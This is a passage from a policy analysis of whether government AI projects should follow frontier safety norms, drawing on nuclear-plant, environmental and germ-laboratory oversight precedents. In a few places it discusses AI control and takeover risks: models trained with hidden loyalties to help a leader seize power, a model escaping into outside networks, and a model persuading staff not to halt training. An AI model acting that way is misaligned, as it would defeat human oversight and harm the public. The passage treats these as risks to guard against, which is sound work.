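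A technical lock could make a stop rule harder to ignore. Belfield describes such a lock for an international agreement on chips. Under this "multiparty control", the chips for a training run start working only after several parties have approved the run cryptographically. A national project could do the same and give one of the keys to an official outside the project. The president might still pressure that official to approve the run, but that would take a deliberate act that left a record, whereas ignoring a written rule might take no action at all.

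The transparency report changes most, because a classified model needs different reports for different readers. Reviewers with security clearance would see the full test results, the logs and the model itself. A legislative committee would receive the thresholds, the main findings and any waivers. The public would get a short summary with the dates of the tests and the name of the organisation that ran them. If even the project's existence were secret, the government could publish yearly totals of its frontier-scale training runs and the safety waivers it had granted.

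Deeks suggests the American law on covert action as a model for regulating high-risk national security AI, and points to several existing kinds of secret report to Congress. Patel replies that these procedures are designed for separate, identifiable actions, while a military AI system may run all day. Her objection is a good one for AI in use but weaker for AI in training, since a training run has a start, an end and a measurable size. She also worries that general public explanations would turn into boilerplate. But dates and totals would be harder to write vaguely than a statement of principles.

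**Incident reporting** must be fast and reach someone outside the project. To make it fast, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends adapting CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But those officials may be the people who ordered the project, so a copy should also go to a security-cleared body that does not answer to the project's leaders.

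The victims of an incident also need a warning. If a secret model escaped into a hospital's network, the government could tell the hospital which machines to disconnect and what traces to look for without explaining where the attack came from.

Cleared outside evaluators would enter the site and report to cleared officials elsewhere, much as inspectors did at Groom Lake. They would also need the right to say that the project had withheld evidence, as METR could when it assessed Anthropic. If the model is secret, they might be able to say so only to the legislature, but without that right nobody could tell whether a favorable report was based on all the evidence.

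### Risks that come mainly from states

The company norms assume that a developer does not want its model to help anyone attack a power grid. A government may train a model for that purpose and remove the safeguards that make a commercial model refuse. A threshold based on the model's hacking ability would then be of little use, because reaching it would mean the project had succeeded. More useful thresholds would cover whether the model stays within its permitted targets, whether operators can stop it, and how well the project protects the weights. Theft is a serious danger. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals.

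A government's suppliers can sometimes refuse to take part. Anthropic refused when the Pentagon insisted that defence software be available for "all lawful purposes", but the refusal had a limited effect. By September 2026, Vincent reported, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. It also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company is fighting in court. A government that trains its own model has no supplier to refuse it, though its engineers could still object.

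A model could also help a leader seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, observes that people who seize power have needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders, but advanced AI systems could replace both. The paper describes three dangers: systems that openly serve a particular leader, hidden loyalties trained into a model, and powerful abilities that only a small group can use.

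A company's chief executive could attempt some of this, but a head of government already has an army, legal authority and the power to classify the evidence. Belfield similarly worries that a national project concentrates power that its operators could turn against democracy. An exemption would increase the danger by keeping out the people most likely to discover a hidden loyalty. Davidson and his colleagues recommend audits for such loyalties, clear rules on legitimate use and shared control over the most powerful systems. They would avoid centralising development in one project unless it was needed to reduce other risks.

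Armed forces could object that they need systems that reliably obey, because a model that questioned orders during a battle might get people killed. But most armed forces already expect soldiers to refuse a plainly illegal order, such as one to arrest the legislature. A military model could likewise follow lawful orders from the chain of command without being loyal to whoever is at the top. Developers may not be able to train models to make this distinction reliably, so evaluators should test for it before the armed forces depend on the model.

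Belfield argues that a national project could also make other governments fear for their security, sovereignty, prosperity and prestige, and that they might respond by speeding up their own work or threatening conflict. Secrecy can add to these fears, because a rival that knows nothing about a project's limits has to plan for the worst. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing ways to verify a future international agreement, including controls built into AI chips, so that a government would not have to rely on a rival's word.

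Belfield thinks a project shared by the United States and its allies could better signal peaceful intentions than a purely national one. It would plausibly reassure the allies, because they would have a say in what the project did. It is less likely to reassure China, which would face the combined chips, money and engineers of many countries and might reasonably find that more alarming than an American project alone.

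### An open scientific model and a secret cyber model

Suppose a national laboratory trains a frontier-scale model for chemists and biologists and plans to publish its weights. An intelligence agency trains a model of the same size to find flaws in foreign military networks and operate inside them.

The case for exempting the scientific model is very weak. Foreign governments will be able to download it on the day of its release, so hiding its general abilities achieves nothing. A few weeks of testing would hardly damage the country's defence, and outside scientists are well qualified to judge the results. The laboratory should withhold some details, such as the exact questions on which the model gave useful help with a pathogen, but companies do that too. Because nobody can recall published weights, the laboratory has even more reason than a company with an online service to finish testing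 before release.

The agency has a strong case for keeping the secret model's abilities and targets out of public documents. There is also some case, though a weaker one, for avoiding delay, since a sudden attack might make the agency want to use the model before testers had finished. A fair rule would allow a short written waiver for a particular operation, with immediate notice to the outside body. The waiver could postpone some tests, but it should not let the agency run the model without working containment, because an escape could make the crisis worse.

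| Norm | Open scientific model | Secret cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Outside testers finish before the weights go online | Cleared testers from another agency work during training and before use |
| Frontier AI framework | Public, with thresholds for withholding the weights | Classified, with thresholds for containment, theft and permitted targets |
| Transparency report | Public, except for hazardous details | Full version for cleared reviewers, findings for the legislature, basic facts for the public |
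| Incident reporting | Same authority and deadlines as for companies | Same deadlines, but to a cleared body outside the project |
| Access for outside evaluators | Access before release, and free testing afterwards | Cleared evaluators who can tell the legislature if evidence is missing |

The two cases can merge if the intelligence agency downloads the laboratory's scientific model and trains it further on secret information about foreign networks. As with Intern-S1, tests of the original would reveal little about the new version, so the cleared testers would have to start again.

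## How public bodies have fared under safety rules

Governments have run hazardous facilities under safety rules for decades, leaving a record of how well they comply. In the United States, public facilities have broken two major environmental laws somewhat more often than comparable private ones, although later studies complicate that finding. The history of the country's nuclear weapons plants is more troubling, because the department that ran them also judged their safety. By contrast, laboratories that handle dangerous germs follow one set of rules, whether their owners are public or private.

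### Power plants, hospitals and water systems

A fair comparison needs public and private facilities that do the same work under the same law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares such facilities under two American laws. The Clean Air Act limits pollution from sources such as power plants and hospitals, and the Safe Drinking Water Act limits contaminants in tap water. The study covered 3,102 power plants, 1,009 hospitals and 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Public bodies owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The air records ran from 2000 to 2011 and the water records from 2010 to 2013.

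Konisky and Teodoro expected public bodies to do worse than private firms for several reasons. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a city waterworks has to win political support for higher charges. A public body also has less to lose by breaking the rules, because it rarely has competitors and a regulator can hardly close it down. The regulator knows that a fine on a city takes money from the people the law protects, and that the city may have powerful allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court rulings over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

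Comparing raw violation rates would be misleading, because public facilities may be larger or serve poorer places. The study therefore used regression, which estimates the effect of ownership while holding other factors constant. These included the facility's type or size, its earlier violations and penalties, local poverty and unemployment, the state and the year. For water utilities, the model has the form

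log(expected violations in a year) = β × G + the other factors,

where G is 1 for a public utility and 0 for a private one. If β is positive, public utilities commit more violations.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act: any noncompliance during the year | 1 percentage point more likely (9% of the average) | Yes |
| Clean Air Act: "high-priority violator" status | 1 percentage point more likely (20% of the average) | Yes |
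| Drinking water: health violations a year | 0.02 more (14% of the average) | Yes |
| Drinking water: monitoring violations a year | 0.18 more (29% of the average) | Yes |
| Clean Air Act: any punitive measure after a violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Clean Air Act: financial penalty after a violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Drinking water: formal enforcement after a violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

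The percentages for water utilities understate the difference between public and private ones because they divide it by the average for the whole sample. In this kind of model, public ownership multiplies the expected number of violations by e^β. The estimates of β are 0.48 for health violations and 0.55 for monitoring violations, so a public utility is expected to commit about 1.6 times as many health violations and 1.7 times as many monitoring violations as an otherwise identical private one. Health violations were rare under either kind of owner, at about one per utility every seven years.

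The evidence that public bodies break more rules is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them more leniently, since only one of the three enforcement gaps is statistically significant. But when Konisky and Teodoro extended the air analysis to every type of facility that reports to federal regulators, the compliance gap was no longer significant, probably because the facilities had too little in common.

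Most of the public power plants and water utilities belonged to local governments. The federal government owned only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities. A national laboratory that trains a frontier model can more easily afford the equipment it needs to follow the rules than a small city's waterworks can, which makes violations less likely. But it also has much stronger political allies, which makes them more likely. Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's announcement of the study, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

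### Studies that complicate the finding

*Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) analyzed more than two million violation records and also found more health violations at public water systems than at private ones. But it found fewer monitoring and reporting violations at public systems, whereas Konisky and Teodoro had found more. The samples may explain part of the disagreement, because the earlier study left out utilities that served fewer than 10,000 people.

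Fu and his colleagues suspect that some private systems skip water tests because breaking a reporting rule costs less than removing the contamination a test might find. The researchers saw in regulators' notes that many private systems had missed a required sample and never supplied it later. If they are right, some private systems have good health records only because they skipped tests that would have found contamination.

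Any comparison of AI developers would have the same problem. A laboratory that never tests whether its model can help with a bioweapon has no bad result to report, so a count of reported incidents could make the most careful developer look the worst.

Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson examined a third law, the Clean Water Act, which limits what facilities discharge into rivers and lakes. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises their results for 2,515 large facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. Municipal sewage works exceeded their discharge limits more often than private facilities did, but reported more diligently. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, exceeded their limits less often than private ones.

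Earnhart and Jacobson's most surprising result is that government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took enforcement action against them. They could detect no such effect at private facilities. This counts against the theory that penalties deter governments less. One possible reason is that public managers care about the embarrassment even if taxpayers pay the fine. The result is encouraging for enforcing rules against government AI developers, but these facilities had to report what was in their waste water, often against numerical limits, and regulators have no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

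Ownership by a powerful national government may be a different matter. Eaton and Kostka (2017), in *Central Protectionism in China*, found that companies owned by China's central government had often defied environmental rules. Six firms accounted for 62% of the 2,370 violations they counted. The count shows that strict rules on paper had not been enough to control some of the state's most important companies. It doesn't show that state firms behaved worse than private ones of the same size, because energy companies pollute heavily whoever owns them.

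### The Energy Department's weapons plants

After the Second World War, Congress put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of making nuclear weapons. The commission later also regulated private nuclear power. In 1974 Congress separated the two jobs and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license commercial reactors. The weapons plants went to another agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy.

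The new regulator had almost no authority over the weapons plants. The Department of Energy wrote the plants' safety rules, hired the contractors that ran the plants and decided whether those contractors had complied. This was self-regulation, and the department also had production targets to meet. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, cites an earlier study which found that production had taken priority over safety because of the urgency of the Cold War.

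The results became public during the 1980s. In 1983 the department declassified a report showing that the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had lost or could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury. The department argued that hazardous waste law did not apply to the plant, but a federal court disagreed in 1984. That same year, people living near the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio learned that it had released uranium dust and polluted nearby wells. Some had assumed from its official name, the Feed Materials Production Center, that it made animal feed. In 1986 the department released about 19,000 pages of records on Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. They described large releases of radioactive material since the 1940s, including a deliberate one.

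This history is good evidence that secrecy and pressure to produce can stop a department from supervising itself properly. It is weaker evidence that governments are worse than companies on safety. Private contractors ran the plants day to day, many private chemical firms also polluted heavily in those years, and there was no privately owned bomb factory to compare.

The comparison may even be too optimistic for AI. Uranium stays in the ground for decades, so people living near a plant can eventually test their wells for it. But if a secret model broke into outside computers during training, the clearest evidence might be logs that the developer holds and could delete.

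### A safety board that can only advise

Accidents at the commercial reactors of Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 added to the distrust. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees about 100 of the Department of Energy's defence nuclear facilities. The president nominates its five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board has about 110 staff, some of whom work permanently at the most important sites.

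GAO explains that the board cannot write regulations or fine the department. Its main tool is a formal recommendation, which works in four steps:

1. The board votes on the recommendation, sends it to the energy secretary and publishes it for comment.
2. The secretary must answer in writing and may accept or reject it.
3. If the secretary accepts, the department writes a plan for carrying it out.
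4. The board reports to Congress every year on its recommendations and on any unsolved safety problems.

The most recent recommendation, from January 2024, concerned trucks that carry radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory's safety analysis had left out some plausible accidents, such as a truck going off a steep cliff. The board asked the department to correct the analysis and strengthen its rules for moving such material.

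The secretary can reject a recommendation and has done so. In 2019 the board called for better protection of workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The department refused. The board then required an annual progress report, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

The board has much more power to get information than to make the department obey it. By law, the department must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the board considers necessary. The secretary can deny access to a person who lacks the right security clearance or has no need for the material, but cannot refuse access only because the material is secret. The board also publishes regular reports on what its staff see at the weapons sites. Its work shows that outsiders can inspect some of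 the country's most sensitive work and still tell the public a good deal about its safety.

The board has not had five members since 2017, and in January 2025 it fell below the three it needs for a quorum. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the acting chairman's departure that October left Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term ending in October 2027. Since January 2026, after a year without a quorum, the board has been unable to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings, so the energy secretary has had no new recommendations to answer.

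The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has also lost some of its access to the energy department. In an April letter to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, the board (2026) complained that the department had cut off meetings, databases and reports that the board's staff had used for years. By July, the board's report to Congress listed eight outright refusals in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration had shut the board's staff out of a regular call about safety.

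Some of the refusals concern serious hazards. At the Pantex plant in Texas, workers use electrical testers while assembling and dismantling nuclear warheads, and stray current could be dangerous. The administration paused the board's review of these testers while considering whether the board had jurisdiction. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety requirements at Pantex, because it had meant those reviews only for internal use.

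The department holds that the secretary may decide what falls within the board's jurisdiction. Its officials have also argued that some documents concern decisions nobody has made yet, or facilities the board does not oversee. The last point has some force, because not all work at the Nevada site is defence nuclear work. But the law refers to what the board considers necessary, so the board has the better legal argument. It can do little with that argument except complain to Congress.

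The department is rewriting its rules for the national laboratories. *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026) reported in August that the changes were meant to streamline oversight. The board says it has not seen many of the drafts that affect nuclear safety. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

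For most of three decades, the department cooperated with the board. An adviser without powers can evidently be useful for a long time if the people it advises want to listen. That cooperation has broken down just as the department is raising production at its weapons sites, when safety advice is most likely to be inconvenient. But the law still requires the board to tell Congress whenever the department refuses it information, so outsiders at least know what is missing.

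This is the closest precedent for a government AI developer, because the same department oversees Argonne, Livermore and the other national laboratories. The main difference is that AI development moves faster. A weapons plant changes slowly, so inspectors who lose access for six months can often catch up. In that time, a laboratory could train a model, put it to use and send copies elsewhere.

### Ohio's fines and the answer from Congress

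A legislature can go further and let an outside authority fine the government's own agencies. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1992, after a dispute over the Fernald plant. Ohio had sued the Department of Energy in 1986 for polluting land and water around the plant. May's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1993) describes a six-year struggle in which the federal government relied, as it usually did, on sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue or fine a government without its consent.

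In *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court considered what a state could do when federal facilities broke state pollution rules that Congress had told them to obey. The Court held that Congress had consented only to coercive fines, which pressure someone to follow a court order, and not to punitive fines, which punish past violations. Part of its reasoning was that the relevant penalties applied to any "person" who broke the law, and the general definitions of that word did not include the United States.

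If a federal plant dumped solvent illegally from January to June and stopped in July, Ohio could not fine it for those six months. The state could ask a court to forbid further dumping, then seek a fine if the plant disobeyed. A plant manager who expected this had little financial reason to obey the law before someone sued.

Congress responded within six months by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act. The Act made federal agencies liable for both kinds of fine for breaches of hazardous waste law and added them to the definition of "person". It also let the Environmental Protection Agency issue orders to other federal agencies. The Department of Energy received a three-year grace period for stored waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, because the department lacked plants to treat it.

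The Act has gaps. It protects individual officials from paying the fines themselves, and the president can still exempt a site for a year at a time, as President Clinton did for the air base near Groom Lake. Congress did not amend the Clean Water Act in the same way, so a state still cannot punish a federal facility for past water pollution.

Even the weapons laboratories have faced fines. In February 2014, a drum of waste burst in an underground store in New Mexico and released radiation. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with an unsuitable absorbent. State regulators proposed fines of about $54 million, and the Department of Energy eventually agreed to spend about $74 million in New Mexico, much of it on roads, water systems and emergency facilities. The settlement may have been a mild punishment, since taxpayers bore the cost and some of the spending helped the department's own operations.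 Still, the department had to negotiate with a regulator it did not control.

The Federal Facility Compliance Act is the best evidence here that a government can give up its immunity from fines when legislators want it to. States could fine federal facilities only because Congress had consented, and Congress would have to consent for AI too. Hazardous waste, though, is unusually easy to regulate through fines, because an inspector can count drums, read labels and check how long the waste has been stored. Some AI rules are equally definite, such as a deadline for reporting an incident or a duty to publish a document. But an agency could argue for years about whether it had met a duty to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

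### One rule for public and private germ laboratories

American law on dangerous germs mostly applies regardless of who owns the laboratory. After someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress tightened the rules for several dozen "select agents", which include anthrax bacteria, the Ebola virus and the poison ricin. Any "entity" that wants to keep them must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, whose regulations define the word to include federal, state and local agencies as well as universities and companies.

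A registered laboratory must have safety and security plans, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks the people who will have access. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, runs the programme with the Agriculture Department.

The programme has used its powers against public bodies. In 2007 the CDC suspended all work with select agents at Texas A&M, a state university that had failed to report an employee's infection with *Brucella* bacteria. The university later paid $1 million to settle the case.

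In June 2014, staff at one of the CDC's own laboratories in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for colleagues who worked with less protection. They used a method that nobody had shown would kill the spores, watched for growth for only 24 hours and sent the samples on. They discovered the mistake about a week later, when bacteria appeared on test plates that they still had only because a steriliser wasn't working. Dozens of employees might have breathed in live spores, although none fell ill.

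On 1 July, a scientist clearing out a government storeroom near Washington found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, at least two of which still contained live virus. By international agreement, only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia may keep smallpox virus. The programme's rules applied to the vials, but they had never been registered because nobody knew they were there. A public body can't follow a rule about something it has lost track of, and it can lose track of copies of model weights much more easily than vials.

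A third case involved slow reporting. A CDC laboratory accidentally mixed a deadly strain of bird flu into a milder sample and sent it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. The recipients told the CDC laboratory about the contamination in May, but CDC leaders did not hear about it until July.

The government responded quickly once these events became public. The CDC closed the two laboratories responsible for the anthrax and flu mistakes and stopped sending out material from its high-security laboratories. Inspectors from the Agriculture Department, who check the CDC's laboratories so that the agency does not inspect itself, found that disinfectant had expired and that anthrax was kept in unlocked refrigerators. Congress held a hearing within days. In October the White House paused federal funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, partly because of the accidents.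 From 2017 the programme required laboratories to prove that their methods for killing germs worked.

None of this prevented the next failure, which the army discovered in 2015. For about a decade, its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead. Nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad had received it, either directly or through other laboratories. In 2017 Congress's auditors warned that the regulatory programme was not fully independent, because both of its parent departments ran laboratories that it regulated.

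These accidents do not prove that federal laboratories are less careful than private ones, because federal laboratories do much of the most dangerous work and the programme's public reports give only national totals. The evidence for a common rule is that it gave one department the authority to inspect another, and that the regulator used similar powers against a military laboratory. In 2019 the CDC ordered the army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop its work with select agents because of problems with how it decontaminated waste water. The CDC enforced the order even though it withheld some of its reasons on national security grounds, and the laboratory began to resume the work about four months later.

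An AI regulator would find it harder to tell when to give such an order. Live anthrax grows on a plate within days, and an infected worker eventually falls ill. But a model's dangerous abilities may stay hidden until a tester uses the right tools or asks the right question. The Dugway samples show that even a simple biological test can fail for ten years if everyone trusts the method and nobody outside the laboratory checks it.

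## Who could hold a government developer to account

Federal inspectors can shut down a germ laboratory no matter who owns it, but no American body has equivalent authority over a government's AI model. Several institutions could fill part of the gap. To compare them, it helps to ask whether each one can see the model, whether it can stop the work, whether it is independent of the project's leader, and what happens if the leader ignores it.

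### The Hastings-Woodhouse design

Hastings-Woodhouse designed seven "safety features" from scratch as checks for a centralised American project, though she took no position on whether the project should exist. She drew on semi-structured interviews, which are good for collecting ideas but cannot show that the ideas would work. No government has tried all seven together.

Technical staff would also have to report on a model whenever one of her three triggers for testing it (time, computation or new abilities) was met. The scheduled reports would be due about every quarter. A quarterly report could miss a sudden jump in ability, and the list of abilities that trigger a report could omit one that nobody had thought of. The reports would go to a board, named officials in the executive branch, an audit team and a team that monitors risk, so the project's director could not hide a bad result.

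Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, a staff member could order a duty officer to stop a training run. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had become good at talking people out of stopping it. In her example, the staff would justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and the board and a senior official would hear of any credible threat within several more. The president could also order a halt, but that order would go through the duty officer too, because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks. As a further guard against sabotage, Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause and the audit or risk team must answer quickly.

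The board of civilian experts would have the same access to data centres, people and information as on-site contractors. Congress would authorise it to refuse a training run at a new level of computation, or particular research uses of a finished model. A simple majority could approve a new testing method, but resuming a paused run would take a supermajority. The board would judge only technical safety, so it could stop the project but not decide how to negotiate with China afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where four physicists advised the committee that considered using the atomic bomb. They were not full members, and their advice was not binding.

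Internal auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing a special inspector general for this. Congress creates such a post to oversee one programme, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each major step. She would keep this team independent of the project's leaders, who have reasons to want a low estimate.

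An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel that had to try to settle the dispute, not just record it. The employee could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and could also appeal.

### What the design assumes

The design relies on the president not interfering with the board. Hastings-Woodhouse modelled its appointments partly on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members were supposed to have legal protection from arbitrary dismissal. In June 2026, nine months after she published, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably do the same to members of dozens of similar commissions.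 Members of a board with binding power over a federal project would very likely be just as easy to dismiss.

Congress could still protect the board's decisions in other ways, and the Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, minimum attendance and supermajority votes. The strength of a supermajority rule would depend heavily on how the law counts votes. If the law requires a four-fifths majority, a five-member board that votes 3–2 to resume a paused run falls one vote short. If only sitting members count, the president can dismiss the two dissenters and the board can then approve the run 3–0. If the law requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the run stays paused at least until the Senate confirms a replacement.

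The law should also bar temporary members and require the project to stop whenever the board lacks a quorum. When the nuclear safety board lost its quorum, it stopped issuing formal recommendations, but the weapons work continued.

Finding qualified members would also be hard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, so a board of eminent researchers might be unable to judge a safety case. She suggests recruiting from METR and similar nonprofits. But Gyges's complaint that METR is too close socially to the people it evaluates would apply here, especially if the project had hired most of the companies' engineers.

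The hardest problem is political. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model far more capable than today's, so a board that faithfully required one might stop the project for years. A government that had started the project to beat China would be reluctant to create such a board, and tempted to abolish it the first time it refused approval.

Barnett and Scher oppose any national project. They rate its risk of misuse as low, because a single guarded project would spread dangerous abilities less widely, but they rate the risks of losing control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. They would rather build an international "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Their ratings are judgements, and they admit the alternative would be difficult to implement. Still, they are right that a domestic board does little for people in other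 countries.

A smaller public laboratory could use much of the design without waiting for Congress. Argonne, for example, does not need a plan for nuclear threats from a rival, but its managers could adopt the reporting triggers, the stop rule and the dissent panel as internal policy.

### Committees of Congress

Congress can already ask questions about a government model. In a July letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited its authority under House rules to investigate "any matter" at "any time". The intelligence and armed services committees approve secret budgets and have staff with security clearances. Their members do not work for the president, although those in the president's party may be reluctant to embarrass the White House.

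The main weakness of legislative oversight committees is that they depend on agencies to tell them which programmes exist. The CIA began its secret detention and interrogation programme in 2002. It briefed a few senior legislators, but the full Senate Intelligence Committee did not hear about the programme until September 2006, on the day President Bush revealed it to the public. A frontier model could go from first plans to daily use in much less time.

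Congress can stop a project by cutting off its funding. It did this in 2003 to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to search vast collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The programme closed, but journalists later reported that parts of it had moved to the National Security Agency under new names. Model weights would be even easier to move. A spending ban on a dangerous model should therefore cover every copy, whichever agency holds it.

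### Inspectors general and national auditors

An inspector general is an official inside a government agency who investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. There are 70 inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Most can read their agency's records, demand documents by subpoena and hire their own staff. They can also investigate contractors. The Energy Department's inspector general could therefore examine a model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which a contractor runs, although few auditors would know how to test one.

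Some department heads can block an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds. The law gives this power to the defence secretary but not the energy secretary, so an inspector general would have a stronger position at a nuclear weapons laboratory than at a military one.

An inspector general cannot order anyone to stop work, and their strongest formal warning is the "seven-day letter". It reports a particularly serious problem to the head of the agency, who must send it unaltered to Congress within a week. That is slow compared with AI training. If the Energy Department used its planned supercomputers at a tenth of their combined peak speed, a training run could reach 10^26 operations before the letter reached Congress.

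Inspectors general can help hold very senior people to account. Ali and Stewart (2025), in *'Assault on oversight'*, cite a former official who said that the bribery case against a retired four-star admiral began with a tip to an inspector general's hotline. The admiral received a six-year prison sentence.

Inspectors general have lost much of their independence since January 2025. That month, President Trump dismissed 18 of them, including the Energy Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. The Congressional Research Service reports that vacancies have stayed high since then and that some offices have political appointees in management. One early analysis found that some offices published far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026. No special inspectors general are now operating, so Congress would have to create the one Hastings-Woodhouse wants.

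The Pentagon has also made complaints riskier. In autumn 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its inspector general to identify people who complain, dismiss complaints that seem "non-credible" and meet tighter deadlines, according to the Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*. Hegseth said the office had been "weaponized", and officers accused without good evidence can wait a long time for their names to be cleared. But an engineer on a small classified project would be easy to identify and might well stay silent. A lawyer who used to work in the office told Nextgov/FCW that Hegseth and Trump had "chilled the ability for anybody to come forward" (*Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence*, 2025).

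The White House budget office then withheld money from the council that coordinates the inspectors general, shutting the council down for more than a month in autumn 2025. The websites of several inspectors general went offline, along with forms for reporting wrongdoing. A bill in Congress would abolish the council and give some of its work to the budget office, according to *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General* (2026) by CREW, an ethics group that opposes the bill. The budget office also writes the rules for civilian agencies' AI, so the bill would give it influence over the officials who check whether agencies follow those rules.

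The council has real faults. *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that over four and a half years the committee that handles complaints against inspectors general received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigation reports. About two weeks after GAO released its findings, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee demanded a plan to fix the problems, as that committee announced in *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* (2026). A national auditor is supposed to work this way, finding problems that legislators lack the time to look for but have the power to act on.

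The Government Accountability Office is better protected than the inspectors general because its head serves a 15-year term and the president cannot dismiss them without Congress. It also has staff who understand technology. But intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits, and it can only make recommendations.

### Courts and freedom of information

A court can order a federal project to stop, and an official who disobeys risks punishment for contempt. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam because completing it would have wiped out an endangered fish, which the law flatly prohibited. The order held until Congress exempted the dam.

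Judges offer weaker remedies when a law requires only a procedure. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued to get their jobs back. Government lawyers argued that the president could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could then give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that losing those 30 days "is not irreparable harm". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

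An AI law could fail in the same way. If a laboratory trained a model without telling the regulator, a judge might declare this unlawful but let training continue, since the laboratory could send the notice the next day. Congress could prevent this by requiring in the law that training stop until the developer has complied.

A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff whom the project has harmed or is about to harm, and people cannot sue over a model they have never heard of. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, and it has helped people who live near dangerous sites. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a man in Washington State asked for maps of how far an explosion at a naval ammunition depot might reach. The Navy refused, citing an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court rejected that argument but noted that the government could still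 withhold such information by classifying it.

The public could use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain test results for an open scientific model but not for a secret one. Even for an open model, the results might belong to the contractor that runs the laboratory. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records subject to the Act, even though the government had paid for the research. The Energy Department can avoid this problem by stating in its contracts that it owns all safety test results.

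### Whistleblowers on classified projects

If nobody outside a project knows about it, oversight may depend on an employee speaking up. A 1998 US law lets people who work for intelligence agencies, including contractors, take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

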